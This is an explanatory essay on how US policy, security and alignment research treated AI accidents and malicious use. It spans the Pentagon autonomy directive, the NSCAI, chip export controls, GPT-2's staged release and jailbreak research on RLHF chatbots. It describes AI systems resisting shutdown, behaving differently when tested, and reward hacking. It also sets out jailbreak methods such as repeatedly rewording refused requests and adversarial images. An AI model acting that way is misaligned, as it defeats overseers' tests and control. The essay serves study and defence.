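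The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) prints all the responses. In one of the gloomiest, Manuel Beltran of the defence contractor Boeing wrote that artificial general intelligence had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". A private citizen asked whether anyone had seen *Terminator*, then imagined a machine that understood people could turn it off and did not want that, which is close to MIRI's argument about off switches.

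President Obama considered hacking a more immediate concern than machines taking over. Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016) quotes a *Wired* interview in which he recalled telling his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile governments and other groups breaking into computer systems. He also thought it prudent to have benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If it came in three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out.

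Obama's view was close to that of his science advisers, and he did not claim that AI could never be more than a tool. He assigned the present problem, misuse, to the people already responsible for it and left misalignment to a later generation, who were then at school or not yet born. This is good evidence that the split was partly a deliberate division of work.

### The Pentagon's worry about weapons that fail

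In November 2012, the year of Karnofsky's critique, defence officials issued Directive 3000.09, which set rules about machines doing things nobody intended. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. According to the National Science and Technology Council's summary, senior officials must approve such weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, and the directive also requires rigorous testing and training. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

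The directive's stated purpose was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon group that drafted it. He developed the argument behind it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and his book *Army of None* (2018). One of his main examples is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes have accidents however careful their operators are. He argued that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on how much damage it could do before a person could step in.

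He also pointed out that identical machines fail together. Suppose 100 gunners watch the same aircraft, and each independently has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a missile and firing. On average, one of them fires. If 100 automatic batteries run the same software, and one aircraft in a hundred triggers a fault that makes them fire, the average is still one wrong shot per aircraft. But when the fault occurs, all 100 batteries fire at once, which might start a war between two nuclear powers.

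This work is the best evidence against the idea that security people thought only about malicious actors. Still, the directive lists failures such as human error, software faults, jamming, enemy hacking and surprises on the battlefield, none of which clearly covers a system that learned the wrong goal and pursued it competently. The Pentagon also wanted weapons robust enough to prevent "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Here the phrase means that someone else takes control, whereas alignment researchers use "loss of control" to mean that nobody is in control.

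### A commission to win the competition

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its mandate, as quoted in the commission's *Final Report*, was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defence needs. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. The other 13 commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose companies sold computing services to the government. Given this mandate, and with several members whose companies had AI to sell, the commission was never likely to conclude that the country should slow down.

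The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence delivered its final report on March 1, 2021, but its outlook is clearest in the introduction to its *Draft Final Report* (2021), dated that January. The *Draft Final Report* called AI technologies potentially "the most powerful tools in generations" and AI itself the "quintessential 'dual use' technology". The commission expected criminals, terrorists and hostile states to use AI for hacking, disinformation and cheap lethal drones. It also thought China might overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade. It called defending against opponents who had AI without using AI oneself "an invitation to disaster".

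They saw AI as more than a better calculator. In the same introduction, they expected computers to act on parameters that people had not explicitly programmed, "creating choices and taking actions" at unprecedented speed. They saw this as a question of which choices to delegate to machines, and they favored adopting AI quickly but carefully.

*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's final report, argues that AI systems must be reliable because otherwise commanders will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. It describes systems that raise false alarms or miss real threats, break down in unfamiliar conditions, can be compromised by attackers, or treat groups of people unfairly. It recommends continuous testing, monitoring in use, stress tests, and designs that limit the damage when a component fails.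 Most of these measures would also help against a misaligned system, and limiting the damage doesn't require knowing the cause.

The missing threat model matters for testing. One of the commissioners, Andrew Moore, had told a White House workshop in 2016 that the most effective method available was to list the bad outcomes and write a test for each. This method finds the failures that people think of, provided the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A faulty radar program won't change its behavior because it is being tested, but a system that can recognize a test and has something to gain by passing might. The chapter's list of failures would not lead an official to check for this.

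The commission came close to the alignment community's problem in two places. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) discusses aligning how a system behaves in operation with the objectives and trade-offs its designers have encoded. It puts this under democratic values and the rule of law, and its example of a current challenge is software for personnel decisions that might repeat old biases. This takes the encoded objective more or less as given, whereas alignment researchers expect it to be wrong somewhere.

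A short passage in the final report acknowledges that more general AI could bring sudden leaps in capability, and recommends that the government monitor progress and invest in keeping such systems aligned with human goals and values. Five months earlier, the commissioners had received *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, all of which focus on such risks. The commissioners set out detailed plans for chips, recruitment and procurement, but none for this monitoring or investment.

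### Human authority over nuclear weapons

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did best on a problem that arms-control experts already understood, the automation of nuclear launch decisions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it urged the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China for the same promise. Nobody could verify such promises, but the commissioners thought they might still help because the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each country is safer if none of them automates its launch decisions, but a country that suspects its rival of doing so may feel it has to follow. A public promise slightly reduces that suspicion.

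According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, outside experts had pressed for human control of nuclear decisions. They also wanted talks with Russia and China, and automated "tripwires" in command systems to block any escalation that no human had approved. The commission's final report included all of these proposals in some form. Tallinn had also wanted tripwires, so the two groups favored much the same safeguard even though they feared different things.

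The advice influenced policy. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control such decisions. If both countries keep their word, the same rule protects against hackers, software faults and misaligned systems.

The commissioners were more relaxed about other autonomous weapons, though their concern again depended on whose weapons they were. They opposed a worldwide ban and thought existing Pentagon procedures could keep American weapons safe and lawful, but they saw little evidence that rivals had equally rigorous ones. They also asked for research into ways to verify future agreements and to keep such weapons from spreading.

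### Georgetown's CSET, a link between the communities

One commissioner, Jason Matheny, belonged to both communities. He had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and then run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In January 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran at the time, also paid for alignment research, including MIRI's. Zwetsloot, who had just published his Lawfare essay with Dafoe, joined CSET as a researcher.

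A donor that took misalignment very seriously created CSET, one of Washington's main sources of analysis on AI and national security. It did so less than a year after members of both communities had written the 2018 *Malicious Use* report together, which makes it harder to argue that the two sides did not know of each other. But CSET brought little alignment research to Washington. Its analysts mostly studied what officials were already asking about, such as where China got its engineers, data and computer chips. In 2021 Matheny and another CSET scholar, Tarun Chhabra, took senior posts in the Biden White House.

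Chips fit the way export officials already worked. A stolen model can be copied easily, but an advanced chip has to be manufactured and shipped. Very few firms can make the best chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines they need to print extremely fine circuits. A rule that binds one supplier can therefore hold back a whole country's production of advanced chips. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* proposed export controls on such chokepoints, partly to slow China's construction of chip factories, and weighed several versions, including one that covered only the circuit-printing machines.

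People concerned about misalignment had their own reason to like export controls, since a larger lead might give American developers more time for safety work. But controls can also convince both governments that they are in a race, and developers in a race cut corners on safety. That would be a structural risk, which neither licensing officials nor alignment researchers have much training in.

### The chip rules and what they leave out

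The commission recommended much the same thing as CSET. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* describes the commission's proposal to limit China's ability to buy the equipment for making advanced chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of both the chips and the equipment to China. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that complied with them. The second Trump administration partly loosened the rules. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

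Enforcement has been the weak point throughout. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that China could not get extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines but was still buying vast quantities of equipment just below that level. Blacklisting a company reduced its purchases when officials applied the rule strictly, but some companies responded by disguising their identities. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* described a "critical gap" between controls on paper and their enforcement. It proposed an agency with its own investigators and systems for tracking goods through the supply chain.

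By late 2026 the main gap in US chip export controls was that Chinese laboratories, which could not freely import the best chips, could rent them over the internet in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19 now requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). At the start of December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to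 Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026).

Moonshot's forecast suggests that the controls can be effective, though their history suggests that people get around them. The controls were backed by laws, officials and penalties, while the commission's advice on testing led to milder measures. The commissioners had wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards for AI testing, and in 2023 it published a voluntary risk-management framework for companies. The US and British governments later set up institutes to test advanced models.

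There was nothing comparable for loss of control. In 2021 no US agency was responsible for finding or stopping an AI system that its developer could no longer direct, and a company that built one was not required to tell anyone. Export officials knew a good deal about which chips had gone to Shanghai or Kuala Lumpur, but they kept no such records for a data centre in Virginia, because its chips had never left the country.

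## Two research agendas that divided accidents from malicious use, 2016 and 2018

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote the list of robot mishaps that the White House reprinted that October. They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wanted other machine-learning researchers to take unintended behaviour seriously without having to believe in superintelligence. They thought extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions", so they wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They illustrated each kind of accident with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

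| Problem | What the robot might do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to work | Its objective covers the mess and omits the vase |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it can't see through | It earns its reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers | Nobody has time to answer a question about every object |
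| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens | It learns by trial and error, and some errors cost too much |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaner on an office floor, or wash a pet with soap | The office differs from the place where it learned |

A designer who thinks of the vase can deduct points for breaking it, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. A more general remedy is to penalize any change. If *s*₀ is the state of the room when the robot starts and *s* is its state now, the robot loses points in proportion to *d*(*s*, *s*₀), the distance between the two. But this robot would also try to stop the staff from moving their chairs, because it loses points for changes no matter who causes them. A better rule compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. However, stopping suddenly can be dangerous,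 for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

Amodei and colleagues also considered limiting the robot's influence, measured by how many outcomes it can choose between. By that measure, a robot that can only choose whether to press a button has one bit of influence, even if the button cuts power to a million homes.

Reward hacking is hard to prevent for a similar reason. Normally, a robot that cleans more also uses more bleach, so bleach use looks like a fair measure of its work. But if the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people use it as a target.

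Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to get worse as systems became more autonomous. They wrote that a system that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, while people may be unable to correct one that runs an industrial process. This is Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, applied to systems that engineers were already building.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) expresses strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but leaves all of it to others. Near the end, a list of related problems gives one line to "security", meaning attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal fooling a face recognizer. Another line covers "abuse", where the criminal controls the system and uses it to attack someone else. The paper cites six works on security but only one on abuse, an open letter against autonomous weapons.

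### The other half of the subject

On 19 and 20 February 2017, Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and participants then worked in groups to identify possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and achievable. A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the results of the workshop and their further research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

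*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases where a person or organization uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine somebody else's security. It left unintended harm to what it called the AI safety literature, and cited *Concrete Problems* as part of it. It also excluded mass unemployment and any danger that arises between people who mean no harm, such as competitors cutting back on safety to keep up with each other or fast autonomous weapons escalating a conflict. It called these threats "real, important, and urgent", but outside its scope.

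Within those limits they described three domains:

- **Digital security** covers attacks on computer systems, including automated hacking and tailored fraudulent emails.
- **Physical security** covers attacks on people and infrastructure, for example with armed drones or hijacked driverless cars.
- **Political security** covers surveillance, propaganda and faked video.

In all three domains they expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. Their main example of an expanding threat was spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches a victim and writes a personal message. Automation removes the trade-off between the quality and the number of messages, as some invented figures show. In an eight-hour day, a fraudster can send a million identical emails and fool one reader in 100,000, or ten people. If he instead spends half an hour on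 each message and fools one reader in ten, he sends 16 messages and gets one or two victims. Software that writes an equally good personal message every second would send 28,800 in the same time and, at the same success rate, fool 2,880 people.

Some new threats come from using AI to do things that people can't, such as imitating a stranger's voice or steering every drone in a swarm. Others come from weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use. Brundage and colleagues also expected the character of threats to change, with attacks becoming more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI. They thought distance would make some people more willing to attack, because someone who sends a machine to kill does not have to be there or look at the victim.

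"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) also describes a cleaning robot. In its scenario, an assassin buys one for cash and hides a bomb in it. The robot follows a ministry's own robots into the building and spends the day collecting litter and sweeping corridors. When it recognizes the finance minister, it drives up to her and explodes. Unlike the robot in the 2016 paper, which breaks things because its designer failed to specify exactly what he wanted, this one does exactly what its owner wants.

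Their four recommendations were fairly general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm. The field should borrow proven methods from areas such as computer security, above all red teaming, in which an organization has its own experts attack its systems. And the discussion should include more kinds of people. Workshop participants had worried that officials didn't understand the technology and that researchers avoided the subject for fear of hurting the field's reputation and funding.

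### The people behind both papers

Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-authored both papers. The 2018 report lists its 26 authors in order of contribution, with Steinhardt 14th and Amodei last, so neither was a main author. But Amodei had attended the Oxford workshop, as had several people known for their concern about misalignment, including Jaan Tallinn and DeepMind's Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the 2018 report and had supported Paul Christiano, one of the 2016 authors.

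The rest of the list consisted of people who seldom published together. Besides researchers from the two existential-risk institutes, it included Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington, and Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson of the cybersecurity company Endgame. Peter Eckersley came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights. Helen Toner worked for Open Philanthropy and Jack Clark for OpenAI.

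Both papers acknowledged accidents and malicious use, and they divided the work partly for practical reasons. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) focused on problems that researchers could start experimenting on. A graduate student can test in a simulated room whether a robot avoids vases, for example. Such a simulation can't show what a criminal gang will try next, so work on malicious use needed people who had studied criminals, soldiers and propagandists.

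Dividing the work also affected how each group of researchers pictured AI. Brundage and colleagues warned in their conclusion that powerful systems might one day have a "just add your own goals" property, letting anyone who obtained one direct it at will. Amodei and colleagues had spent most of their paper explaining why it is difficult to give a system the goals you intend. If they were right, a terrorist would have the same trouble as an honest designer, though his system could still hurt people. The worst case in each paper therefore depends on an assumption about whether AI does what its users intend, and the other paper mostly doesn't share that assumption. Almost nobody had to reconcile the two views, because they belonged to different research agendas.

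### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

The 2018 report raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing their work for security reasons. OpenAI tried this a year later. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model that had learned to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages and could write passable prose on many subjects. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Amodei, Clark and Brundage, who had all signed the 2018 report, co-wrote the announcement.

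Their reasoning followed the report closely. They feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. They knew some researchers could rebuild it, but hoped withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. They admitted they were not sure the decision was right.

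In May the company announced a "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its original stance. The company would release each larger version after a period of study, while selected partners examined the full model. The credibility scores below come from a Cornell survey in which readers rated how believable each version's text was.

| 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Credibility out of 10 | Situation |
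|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given | OpenAI promises to discuss the strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Partners begin to receive the larger versions |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | OpenAI has spoken with more than five groups that replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | OpenAI releases the full model |

The step from 355 to 774 million parameters added 0.65 points, and the last step added only 0.19. OpenAI gave the small gain from the last step as a reason for releasing the full model. Most of the measured gain was already public by August, so withholding the last version for another three months probably protected very little.

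Other results were more worrying. OpenAI reported that in an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make the model produce white supremacist or jihadist propaganda.

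OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but thought this too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts from people and 10,000 from machines, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each. It catches 9,500 of the machine posts but also wrongly flags 50,000 human posts. At 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, it would catch 9,990 machine posts and wrongly flag 1,000 human ones.

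After nine months, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing it. OpenAI could have missed some misuse, because a successful fake looks like ordinary writing and it had no reliable way to detect one. Still, the 774-million-parameter version had been available to everyone since August, and if it had been very useful to criminals, somebody would probably have noticed. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely when such text was more reliable, and this seems to explain the lack of observed misuse better than the delayed release does.

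### Objections to the delay

Critics concentrated on how easily others could copy GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, estimates that anyone in a hurry could train an equivalent in a month with 80 graphics processors. Amazon rented these out at about $5,300 a month for a group of eight, so the total would be roughly $50,000, and trial and error might double it. That price would stop a prankster but not the governments that were among the propagandists OpenAI had in mind.

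EFF, which had employed a co-author of the 2018 report, accused OpenAI of publishing a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. It wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model, because independent researchers could not study the dangers or look for remedies without it. This criticism was consistent with the 2018 report, which had warned against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial.

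Others defended OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to an appeal in the same magazine for full release, disputed the common belief that access to AI is always good. But in *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced that they had replicated the full model at Brown University, and they published it before OpenAI published its own. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate.

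Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at about $20. He also summarized a retrospective by Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic. Clark compared the episode to trading on a market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. That comparison seems fair, since fraudsters and propagandists did come to use cheap machine-written text, but with later and better models.

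Staged release continued to have supporters. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the model later, but the model leaked 12 days afterwards. A company can therefore lose control of its timetable even if no competitor rebuilds the model. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the model on its own computers and sold access, which let it cut off abusive customers. Brundage and colleagues had also raised this possibility, calling it "central access". Selling access has lasted better than staged release, partly because it also makes money.

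### How the 2018 forecasts turned out

The report's five-year horizon ended in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of the attacks the report described have happened, but several of the clearest cases came after February 2023.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was largely right about the direction of digital security threats. When it appeared in 2018, it reported no known, publicly documented attack that used AI. In 2019 the insurer of a British energy firm said that criminals had used software to imitate an executive's voice and obtain about $243,000. The report had suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person on a video call. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with what looked like his colleagues.

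Automated hacking took longer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. The 2026 International AI Safety Report described criminals and state-linked attackers as using general-purpose AI, but left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had in 2018.

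The report's record on physical attacks is mixed. Six months after its publication, drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuelan President Maduro during a speech in Caracas. Cheap drones then transformed the war in Ukraine. But people piloted most of these drones, and armies used far more of them than terrorists did. The report also described autonomous swarms that pick faces out of a crowd, which have not become a common weapon of small groups.

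In politics, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that forged video would weaken people's trust in what they see. In March 2022, a forged video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender fooled few people. Real images have also been dismissed as fake, as when Donald Trump claimed in 2024 that a genuine photograph of a Kamala Harris crowd was AI-made. The International AI Safety Report found that the use of AI to manipulate people was documented but not yet widespread.

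The report was also wrong about which harms would matter most. It mentions face-swapped pornography, which had just appeared on Reddit, mainly as a warning about fake political evidence. A year later the monitoring firm Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it had counted online were pornographic, and almost all of those showed women. The report also refers to biology as a field with useful rules about publication, but none of its three domains has a section on biological weapons, which later became one of the main misuse concerns for AI companies.

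If AI makes attacks difficult to trace, as the report forecasts, all its other forecasts will be harder to check because the public record will leave out many successful attacks. The report had already noted that investigators may be unable to tell whether a phishing email came from AI, a person or a simple program.

### Testing the accident categories on real failures

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, asked whether the 2016 categories describe what goes wrong outside a laboratory. Their short paper appeared online in 2024, but its newest references date from 2020 and its cases are older. Both authors were then at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of AI. They found real cases that matched three of the five problems.

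The examples chosen for safe exploration were two fatal crashes in which a safety mechanism existed but people failed to use it. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did, and US crash investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida because it could not tell the lorry's white side from the sky. The driver could have braked at any time. Investigators concluded that he relied too much on the automation, and that the car's way of checking his attention didn't work.

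Raji and Dobbe's example of a negative side effect was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over subscribers' privacy. The 2016 paper treats side effects as things that a well-meaning designer forgot to mention, but Raji and Dobbe argue that companies sometimes know a design harms other people and go ahead because it benefits them. They also count harms from building the system, such as those to badly paid workers who label disturbing images.

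The example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million. Privacy law prevented Watson from learning from patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journals. In 2018 regulators approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The centre had already dropped the project without using Watson on patients.

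Raji and Dobbe argue convincingly that organizations cause many accidents that a better objective function would not have prevented. But four hand-picked cases can't show how common this is, and some fit their categories poorly. Watson's failure to keep up with a new drug looks more like distributional shift, and so does the Tesla's confusion about the white lorry. Raji and Dobbe did not test distributional shift or reward hacking, which is arguably the category that has held up best, as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests. The cases also came from a period when few companies had deployed anything like the autonomous agents the 2016 paper discussed.

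### What neither paper covered

Uber's managers neither wrote a faulty objective function nor intended harm, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contains little advice for them and "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" contains none. Both papers also left out competition between companies. The 2018 report mentioned a race to the bottom on safety but excluded it, and the 2016 paper left economics and policy to others. Allan Dafoe, a coauthor of the 2018 report, soon addressed this omission in his essay with Zwetsloot. Neither paper covered the accidental wars Scharre wrote about, although he helped write the 2018 report.

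The Netflix case is hard to classify for a different reason. When a company sells a product knowing it will hurt some people, the designer expects the harm, so the case fits poorly under accidents. It isn't malicious use either, because the company doesn't aim to cause harm. Researchers in AI ethics did most of the work on such cases, which were not a main subject of either paper.

An attack that no person planned also did not fit well in either paper. In the 2016 paper's footnote on abuse, a criminal trained the "smart hacker" program to break into a website. The 2018 report covers only attacks that a person or organization intends. If a program broke into a website because this helped it finish a harmless task, the break-in would count as an accident under the 2016 definition. But the 2016 paper's proposed experiments on side effects involved blocks and vases, and the people who knew how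 to defend a website were working from the 2018 report.

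## When security researchers tested chatbots trained to be harmless

Chatbots brought the two research agendas together because companies used a method from alignment research, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to prevent misuse. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", helped develop RLHF in 2017 to teach a system goals that nobody could write down. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies relied on RLHF to make chatbots refuse requests for things like bomb recipes.

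### How a chatbot learns to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model has only learned to continue text. If someone types the opening of a bomb recipe, it will probably continue it. Developers therefore train the model further on example conversations with good answers, including polite refusals. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(B's score − A's score)). If a refusal scores 2 and a recipe scores 0, the predicted chance that people prefer the refusal is 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

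Companies have people write thousands of harmful requests to train the chatbot on. This works well for requests that resemble the ones in the collection. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) explained to a workshop of security researchers that machine learning researchers have traditionally assumed a system will receive the same kinds of input in use as in training.

Early testers of chatbots mostly made the same assumption. Qi and colleagues report that early red teaming of language models seldom included attacks that security researchers consider routine. They also searched Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five referring to attacks on AI. Word counts are crude evidence, but these suggest that the developers weren't thinking much about attackers.

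Security researchers assume an attacker who rewords a refused request, learns from each answer and changes tactics when the company fixes a weakness. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of the possible wordings of one harmful request. Someone who tries one wording has a 1% chance of getting an answer, but someone who tries 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), if each try is independent. They can then post the wording that worked online for others to use. Security researchers therefore judge defences almost as pass or fail, and a single attack that reliably works can discredit a defence.

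### The first results, in 2023

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots against this kind of opponent. The training seemed to work at first. The best existing text attack made Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language, produce it at most 8% of the time, compared with up to 84% for GPT-2, which had no such training.

Carlini and colleagues suspected that the chatbot had withstood the attack because the attack was weak. They built test cases on GPT-2 for which they had already found a successful input by brute force. The best attack solved only 11% of these cases, and 31% when they let it use ten times as much text. Since the attack missed most of the weaknesses they knew about, its failure against a model is little evidence that the model has none.

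They then attacked open chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. Altered images produced the toxic output they wanted 100% of the time, even from a model trained with RLHF. The harm was slight, since the models were small and the researchers were mostly trying to elicit swear words. When asked how to get away with murdering a neighbour, one attacked model suggested first finding out where the neighbour lived. But Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better attacks would work through text alone. A month later, a group led by Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University showed that text-only attacks worked, including on commercial chatbots.

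### Ten years of warnings

People who studied *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to fool a model, had seen this before. In 2013 researchers found that they could change a picture so slightly that people saw no difference, but an image classifier confidently mislabeled it. Carlini likes to show a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After an invisible change, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

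He used the cat in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he gave to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. He told them that researchers in his field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and had made very little progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve. He showed them a defence from a paper at a leading computer security conference that year. The paper reported that the defence held up under attack, but when Carlini changed one character in the test code, its accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. The best defences had done better, but their progress had levelled off too.

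Carlini expected chatbots to be even harder to defend than image classifiers, because researchers might not be able to tell whether a defence works. Nobody has a formula for "gives instructions for building a bomb", whereas anyone can check whether a classifier has recognized a cat. But he thought text might be easier to defend than images in another way, because there are far fewer possible inputs. He advised against any alignment plan that requires solving adversarial examples first, and ended with "please learn from our mistakes".

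The alignment non-profit FAR.AI had criticized its own field for much the same thing in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). According to the article, alignment researchers had often assumed that models would naturally become robust to attack as they became more capable. FAR.AI's researchers had evidence against this from the board game Go. They trained an opponent for the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

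Alignment researchers were slow to use research on adversarial examples, but not all of them ignored it. In 2022 Redwood Research tried to train a model to write stories without violence, and its staff deliberately searched for prompts that still produced some. A clever person could always find another. It's unclear how much alignment researchers would have gained by paying attention earlier, because the people who studied adversarial examples had no remedy to offer, but they would probably have had better tests and lower expectations for their own methods.

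Robustness matters for misalignment even if no criminal ever uses the model. Many alignment proposals use one AI system to help train or check another, as RLHF does with its reward model. The reward model is a neural network with its own weaknesses, and training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model scores too highly. In effect, the chatbot attacks the reward model, although nobody intended it to. This is the reward hacking described in the 2016 paper. FAR.AI's researchers rated the risk as high for RLHF. They offered openly subjective guesses of a 20% chance that anyone would solve robustness before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that nobody ever would.

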